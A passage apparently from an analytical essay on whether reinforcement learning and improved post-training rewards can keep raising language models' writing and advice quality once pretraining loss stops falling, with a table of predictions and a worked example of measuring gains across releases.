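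Decent evidence points to a limit on what reinforcement learning can add. In Shen's chess experiments, the level at which it stopped helping varied with pretraining loss. Learned rewards can also fail after long training, as Liu and colleagues found.

Opponents reply that nobody has found the limit in practice. Developers keep improving the rewards, examples and checklists, and each improvement may bring out something the previous one missed. They can also add information that pretraining text mostly lacks, such as records of whether advice worked. The roughly linear rise on GDPval fits their view better, since gains should shrink as a limit approaches. But that rise lasted only from GPT-4o to GPT-5, little more than a year.

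If loss keeps falling and post-training keeps getting better, open-ended skills will probably improve and neither side will learn much. The two sides disagree only when one kind of training advances without the other:

| What happens over the next year | The stall view expects | Its opponents expect |
|---|---|---|
| Loss falls, but the company does little to reward good writing | Essays and advice improve anyway | Essays and advice stay the same or get worse |
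| Loss stops falling, and rewards for writing and advice improve | A short period of gains, then very little | Continued gains |
| Loss stops falling, and only training with checkers grows | No gains | Small gains at most, from more careful work |

The first row already favours the opponents a little, since many users complained that GPT-6.2 Astra misunderstood what they wanted, despite its much better base model. But one bad release isn't much evidence, and the complaints were about understanding requests rather than writing essays.

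Settling the second row would take a year or more, but the work could start with several releases on one base model, like the updates to GPT-4o. Suppose expert readers rate a model's advice 40 points below the best its base model could support, and each round of post-training closes a third of the remaining gap. Three rounds would add about 13, 9 and 6 points, or 28 in total. If each round instead added as much as the first, the total would be 40. Readers who didn't know which release they were rating could detect that 12-point difference.
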